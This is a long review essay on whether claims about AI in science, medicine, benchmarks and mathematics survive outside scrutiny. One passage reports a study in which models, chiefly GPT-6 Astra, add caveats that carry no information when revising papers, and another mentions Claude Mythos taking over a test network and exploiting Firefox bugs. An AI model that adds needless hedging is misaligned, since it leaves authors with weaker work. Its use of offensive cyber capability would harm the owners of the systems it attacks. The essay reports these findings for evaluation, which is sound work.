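Stephan Hoyer, who leads a team at Google Research that had reached similar conclusions, called the review a good summary of why he had moved on to weather and climate. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI physics simulations, argued that AI might do better on complex industrial problems, which the review can't rule out. McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every relevant paper, so their 79% is a real rate, but it applies to one narrow area of physics and depends on their judgement of what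 counts as a fair comparison.

In machine learning, the usual claim is that a model is "state of the art". Oh (2026), in *Position*, reports that at major conferences, often more than 30% of papers make this claim in their abstracts. The evidence is usually an average score across several tasks, which can mislead. If model A beats model B by ten points on two tasks and loses by one point on the other eight, A is ahead by 1.2 points on average even though B is better at most of the tasks.

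Oh took up to 20 leading models from each of ten public leaderboards and compared them in pairs. He checked whether the model with the better average had a more than negligible lead relative to the variation between tasks, won on more than 60% of tasks, and would stay ahead if a fifth of the tasks were removed. In just over half of the pairs, that model failed at least one of these tests. The failure rate ranged from 39% on a general knowledge test for language models to 75% on one measure of forecasting, and was below half on four of the ten leaderboards.

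These figures describe pairs of models, not papers, so they don't mean that half of all state-of-the-art claims are false. Someone who only wants the best average can reasonably ignore the other tests. But a reader who takes "state of the art" to mean "better at most things" will often be wrong.

### Attempts to reproduce results

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports an attempt to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without looking at the original code. Raff succeeded with 162 of them (63.5%), counting a success if he could confirm at least three quarters of a paper's claims. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and newer ones were no harder to reproduce than older ones, which is evidence against a recent decline in reproducibility. Raff chose the topics out of personal interest, so the figure may not hold for the whole field.

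AI agents have since made much larger efforts possible. In 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to test 2,226 papers accepted at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, in 19 days, according to Abid in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. In all, 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. Separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

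The other 88% of papers are not necessarily unsound. Some lacked the necessary code or data, and many of the tests were smaller than the original experiments. The agents are also unreliable. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference. The best agent reproduced the chosen result for 41% of papers when the original researchers had released their code, data and trained model, but for only 15% when they had released no code. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the available computing time, so most agents stopped well before the limit. The 23% with false or contested claims is therefore more informative than the 12%, though "contested" includes disagreements that may be resolved in the original paper's favour.

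Iversen, Nasri and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* by comparing papers with their code. They drew 100 papers at random, so their results are a better guide to the whole conference. An AI agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with available code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these discrepancies and judged only 1.7% to be incorrect. Only 8% of the papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. Most of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between what a paper described and what its code did. They make a paper's claims hard to check, but many would not change its conclusions.

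### Measuring the wording

A paper can exaggerate a correct result. According to MIDAS's *Measuring AI Hype*, Jingyi Qiu, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, tried to measure this by asking a language model how much abstracts exaggerate. Qiu found the method useless because the model gave almost every paper two or three out of ten.

Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, found a better method and applied it to 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, a third major conference, between 2017 and 2025. It works as follows:

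1. A language model extracts the methods and results from a paper, leaving out the authors' commentary.
2. A model writes 30 new abstracts from this material, each in the style of a different persona. The personas range from a "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" to famous researchers, and from very cautious to very bold.
3. Another model compares the real abstract with each of the 30 and picks the one that makes stronger claims.
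4. A statistical formula turns these wins and losses into a score, much as chess ratings do. If two abstracts have strengths *a* and *b*, the first should win with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*).

All 30 abstracts describe the same results, so a paper doesn't get a high score merely for having impressive findings. People with computer science degrees judged a sample of the same comparisons, and their majority choice matched the model's 88% of the time.

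The average boldness score of abstracts fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. Scores ranged from about −4.7 to 4.5. After adjusting for year, subfield and peer reviewers' scores, each additional point was associated with about 24 more citations, three more mentions in news outlets and blogs, and two or three more tweets. Boldness had essentially no relationship with reviewers' scores, perhaps because reviewers read the whole paper.

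Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the rise to authors using AI to write. Among papers from 2024 and 2025, they estimate that AI wrote 21% of the text in the boldest tenth of abstracts and 9% in the most restrained tenth. Language models tend to write boldly, but ambitious authors may also be more inclined to use them, so the comparison can't fully separate the two explanations. The links with citations and press coverage are also correlations.

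This method measures how boldly an abstract is worded, not whether its claims are true. An abstract can be bolder than most of the 30 alternatives and still be accurate. The method also can't detect results produced by leakage, which an abstract may describe in dull language.

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, tried to measure overstatement. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers, and had eight language models find the evidence for each claim and score how far the claim went beyond it. Other models' scores matched these reference scores only modestly. The best untrained model reached 0.49 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, and training raised the best result to 0.58. Two human experts checked only 30 of the reference scores. Overstatement is hard to score partly because it is a matter of judgement. "Formally prove" is clearly wrong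 for a paper with no proof, but experts may disagree about whether three experiments justify the word "consistent".

Newer models may instead lead authors to claim less. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT to withstand peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra retracted 8% of the authors' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1%. In a further test, the researchers asked the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and two doctoral students checked its changes against the full papers. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions. Both considered 13 of these justified and one unnecessary.

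The caveats that models added were less useful. Of 60 that the students checked, mostly from GPT-6 Astra, both thought 36 would give a careful reader no new information. AI reviewers nevertheless gave lower scores when Liao and colleagues removed such caveats, while the four people in a reading test found the heavily qualified versions harder to read. The study was small, and models did not add such caveats when asked only to polish the text. But if AI reviewers become common, papers could become more cautious without becoming more accurate.

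### New materials

In late 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures and predicted that about 380,000 of them would be stable. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the structures and suggested that the GNoME paper "does not report any new materials". In their view, GNoME had produced a list of proposed compounds, and a compound should not count as a material until someone shows that it could be useful. AI Snake Oil called the sample "mostly junk".

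DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by the paper and that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. This is good evidence that some of the predictions are correct, but hundreds is a tiny fraction of 2.2 million. It also doesn't answer the critics' main objection, because a compound can exist without being useful. Calling structures "discovered" when nobody had made them was an overclaim, though the predictions may still help chemists decide what to try.

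The second dispute is about whether a robot made new materials. A companion paper reported that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of them in 17 days. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues reanalysed its X-ray data and concluded that it had made nothing new. They argued that the software had often mistaken known compounds, in which different atoms share the same positions at random, for new ones with an orderly arrangement. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the data better than the software did, but maintained that the A-Lab had made the compounds it set out to make. Even on the critics' account, the robot could mix and heat ingredients without help, but the evidence that it made anything new is much weaker.

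In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with help from AI. The paper drew wide press coverage and praise from prominent economists. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin or reliability of the data, or in the research itself, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It had told Toner-Rodgers to request the withdrawal from the preprint server, but he had not done so by then. MIT did not publish its findings, citing student privacy rules.

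Critics of GNoME and the A-Lab could inspect the predicted structures and the X-ray patterns and argue about what they meant. The MIT paper has no reliable data to reinterpret, so its 44% figure isn't evidence about AI's benefits, even as an exaggerated estimate.

### Medicine

Models that do well at one hospital can fail at another, so external validation tests a model on patients its developer did not choose. Epic, which supplies patient-record software to American hospitals, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays and found a score of 0.63. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed two thirds of those who developed sepsis.

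Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before use, and later overhauled it. The study covered only one hospital system, but that is enough to show that Epic's figures did not hold everywhere. It can't show whether the alerts helped or harmed patients, because it compared predictions with diagnoses and did not compare patients treated with and without the model.

A randomised trial can make that comparison. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. Because the women were assigned at random,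 AI is by far the most likely reason for the difference in detection.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily save more lives, since some tumours grow too slowly to do harm. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better measure, because these tend to be the dangerous ones. That number was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI can make screening more accurate and less laborious, but not yet the claim that it reduces deaths.

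Microsoft's study, published in Science in October 2026, reported a much larger advantage for AI in a more artificial test. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

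Simulations are useful because everyone faces the same case and the researchers know the right answer. The results are strong evidence that the system is better than general physicians at this kind of diagnostic puzzle. But a real patient may leave out an important symptom, and a general physician would send many of the hardest cases to a specialist. The study also doesn't show whether patients would recover more often. Microsoft announced the study under the title "Building Medical Superintelligence", which describes the company's goal rather than what the study tested.

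## Whether laboratory announcements survive outside checks

Microsoft published its medical study in a journal, but laboratories announce most of their results in blog posts, and outsiders usually can't test a model until the company releases it. Outside tests often produce a lower figure than the laboratory reported. This is more often because the laboratory chose a flattering way to run or report its test than because it made the figure up, which seldom happens.

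### Exam and benchmark scores

In the best-known early case, OpenAI said in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Eric Martínez of MIT showed in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that this ranking depended on comparing GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Against July candidates, GPT-4 ranked at about the 68th percentile. Against people who passed, it ranked at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. Martínez also doubted the essay marks because the graders had not followed the official procedure. OpenAI left the top-10% figure in its technical report. Its simpler claim that GPT-4 could pass was much safer, since the reported score of 298 out of 400 was comfortably above the pass mark.

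Differences in test conditions explain most of the next dispute. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished math problems on which no earlier model had reached 2%. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI had allowed more computing per problem or used a different selection of problems. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. The 25% was therefore probably a real score for a system that customers couldn't buy. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting about 40% for GPT-5.2, a model available to customers.

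In April 2025 Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous answers. The entry was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version Meta had released came 32nd when the Arena tested it. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants, and denied training on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit".

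*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on the Arena before the launch. Trying many variants inflates the best score even if all of them are equally good, because each score includes some luck and the company can publish the highest one. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study.

Contamination is harder to detect because laboratories don't publish their training data, but one way to look for it is to test models on new problems. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote about 1,200 school mathematics problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models scored about the same on both sets.

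*Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Anthropic for giving contamination only a few of the 244 pages in its report on Claude Mythos. Anthropic concluded that memorisation explained little of the improvement on the benchmarks it checked, but according to the essay, scores fell significantly on the 20% of questions that the model was least likely to have memorised. Those questions may also be harder, so the drop is hard to interpret. The essay also cites a clearer example, an analysis of a benchmark of questions about X-rays. Models beat people on it without seeing any of the images, so a high score can't be evidence that a model reads X-rays.

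### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

A laboratory can also make a claim that nobody outside can test. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck's team at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The team had tested an early GPT-4, from before OpenAI finished its safety training, on unusual tasks such as writing code to draw a unicorn.

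Outsiders could not test the early version of GPT-4 described in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Sébastien Bubeck, the paper's lead author, said in a talk that the model's drawings of unicorns got worse as safety training went on, so a poor unicorn from the public model did not refute the paper's results. Nobody outside OpenAI could search the training data for similar tasks. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that companies were "co-opting the research paper format into P.R. pitches". The research team acknowledged that its approach was subjective and informal.

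The individual examples in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" have held up, since public models soon did most of what the paper described and now do far more. But no test could rule out the title's claim, because it depends on what counts as AGI and "spark" is vague.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Another claim from this period was that language models acquire some abilities abruptly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, got almost no multi-digit sums right, but a larger one began to succeed. People who worried about AI risk took such jumps as a warning that dangerous abilities might arrive without notice.

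Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method often creates the jump. Many tests use "exact match", which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. A model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets all *n* tokens right with probability *p*ⁿ.

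| Accuracy per token | Exact match, 1 token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

From the first row to the last, accuracy per token rises by less than a fifth, while the score on ten-token answers rises more than fivefold. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, the improvement looked much less abrupt. They also found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities on one large benchmark appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

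There are two good replies to Schaeffer's argument. An accountant needs the whole sum to be right, so a jump in exact-match scores can be a real jump in usefulness even if the underlying skill improved smoothly. Some jumps also remain under other metrics. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2024 that on several benchmarks, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even under smoother scoring. Schaeffer's argument explains many of the original examples but doesn't show that every ability grows gradually.

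### Demonstrations

In December 2023 Google released a misleading video in which its Gemini model appeared to chat in real time about a person's drawings and hand gestures. Bloomberg reported that Google had used still images and typed prompts. Google replied that the prompts and answers were real and that it had shortened them. In 2025 it released a Gemini feature that can discuss live video.

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer", with a video of it completing a paid freelance job. The programmer Carl Brown examined the video and found that Devin had not done what the client asked, and that some of the bugs it fixed were in code it had written itself. In January 2025 three researchers at Answer.AI reported that Devin had succeeded at three of the 20 tasks they tried and failed at 14, with inconclusive results on the other three.

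Coding agents now do much larger jobs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude converted a program of about 535,000 lines to Rust in 11 days. Sumner chose to write about this success, so it doesn't show how often such projects succeed, but METR's time horizons, which count failures as well as successes, show a similar improvement. The agent Cognition described in 2024 was roughly what agents became two years later, but its first customers did not get an agent that capable.

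### Mathematics

Specialists can check laboratory announcements most fully in mathematics, because they can establish whether a proof is correct and whether someone had already published it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found correct solutions in existing papers. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, OpenAI staff deleted or revised their posts, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing.

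First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians in February 2026, avoided this problem by using ten research questions whose answers its organisers had not published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. OpenAI at first thought six of the answers were probably right, but accepted that one of these was wrong after experts examined it. Anthropic (2026), a competitor, welcomed the test but cautioned that "the details of how the problems were solved matter a lot".

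The next result was both correct and new. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Prominent mathematicians verified the proof in a companion paper, and one called the question "arguably the best known problem in Discrete Geometry", according to *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), a memo from MIRI, a research institute that warns about advanced AI. Other mathematicians soon built on the proof. Bloom co-wrote one of the follow-up papers, which refutes a conjecture about sums and products.

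#### The ten results of August 2026

OpenAI then announced ten results at once and misdescribed their history. Its press release said that the problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", as quoted by Willison (2026) on 1 August. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University objects that the result on packing balls in high dimensions depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote. OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller calls the pattern systematic and says it points to research misconduct.

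Another result proves that some groups are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can't approximate them in a particular way. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, found that it combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit the earlier work in the paper, and blames a "big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible".

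OpenAI told the magazine that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. It also changed the announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which now says only that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem".

None of this makes the theorems less true or less new. OpenAI's model produced a computer-checked version of all ten arguments, and mathematicians often settle open questions by combining old ideas. Henry Yuen, a specialist, discusses a third result in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. He had proved a weaker theorem in 2016 and always meant to return to the stronger one. A month before the announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on it without making much progress. He calls it one of his favourite problems, though nowhere near the most important in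 quantum information theory. His experience is good evidence that the new model had done something difficult, and that "no progress" was a poor description of the field.

OpenAI also did not report its success rate, and Willison pointed out that it had not said how many problems it had paid to attempt without getting an answer. OpenAI said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Scientific American took this to be the total, while Willison took it to be the cost of each solution.

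#### Navier–Stokes and the question of credit

On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents working under its mathematicians had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents found a case in which the equations for fluid flow "blow up".

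The dispute here was over credit. Two mathematicians, Buckmaster and Alpöge, had been working on related questions and putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had used those sessions. He says OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data, but didn't answer when he asked again about training. He stresses that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the drafts and isn't accusing anyone. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work early.

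Outsiders can check a proof line by line, but they cannot check what went into OpenAI's training data. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone and raises open questions about authorship, credit and access to such tools.

#### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human author of one proof would have earned "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI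 later corrected some other papers.

Three out of 722 is a very low error rate, but it is a minimum, because nobody could have checked everything in a day. Only about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, the proof-checking language, and the three withdrawn papers had none. OpenAI had warned in the release itself that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

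OpenAI also disclosed that it had set the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model got publishable results on roughly 9% of them. This partly addresses Willison's complaint about August and Marcus's about October, although it doesn't show how many attempts or how much computing each success took.

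The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) rejected the whole release as "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It argued that nobody had asked for the work and that an advisory group had told laboratories not to try advanced problems on internal models. These objections concern OpenAI's behaviour towards mathematicians and would apply even if every manuscript were perfect.

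#### What a computer check settles

Lean verifies that a proof follows from its definitions by permitted steps, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the announcement says. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If a file defined "prime" so loosely that every odd number counted, Lean would correctly accept a very short proof, but the proof would only establish a trivial fact about odd numbers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the Lean language, recommends particular tests for code written by AI and notes that nobody had yet applied them systematically to the October papers.

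Physicists checked OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts, who withheld it from the public during the check. At the start of November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones. The theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

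The theory is therefore proved to exist, which solves half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Between October 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI went from claiming other people's solutions to proving major new theorems, but it improved much less at crediting the people whose work those theorems built on.

### From announcement to news

Most people learn about AI from advertisements and news reports and never see the original announcement. *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising* (Zhu, Yao and Lupetti, 2026) analysed 53 promotional videos that companies had made for generative AI products aimed at creative workers, and sorted their techniques into six patterns of hype with 15 subtypes. In one subtype, "black boxing", a video shows the input and the impressive output but leaves out the prompts and the steps between. One company calls its features "magic video", "magic media" and "magic design".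 Zhu and colleagues looked for hype in a kind of advertising where they already thought it was evident, so the patterns show how it works but not how common it is.

Journalists can spread hype while believing that they are criticising it. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines New York Times articles on chatbots from November 2022 to August 2024, six companies' websites, and statements by 17 prominent figures. Bareis identifies four elements in the coverage and publicity: treating language models as sources of knowledge, dwelling on their eerie side, depicting a battle between technology giants, and predicting either apocalypse or salvation. A story about a disturbing chatbot can therefore add to its mystique. But Bareis defines hype as exaggerated and implausible from the outset, so the study can't test which predictions were implausible.

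Sometimes the exaggeration comes from people repeating a lab's results. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Claude Mythos could turn a bug in the Firefox browser into a serious attack 72% of the time, compared with 1% for an earlier model. *Against Credulous AI Hype* points out that Anthropic had tested a version of Firefox without some critical defences, and that nearly all the successes used the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

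The essay made a similar mistake when it cited an "independent" analysis in which small models found many of the same flaws. Commenters replied that the company behind the analysis sells a rival approach and had shown the models the relevant pieces of code. The wider claim about Mythos has held up better. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

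The best measurement of how exaggeration spreads from press releases to news comes from health research. In a 2014 BMJ study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. A third of the releases made stronger claims about cause and effect than the papers did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. They found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage. The link between exaggeration in releases and in news is a correlation, and AI companies may differ from university press offices. But journalists who depend on a company's account of its own model have even less to check it against.
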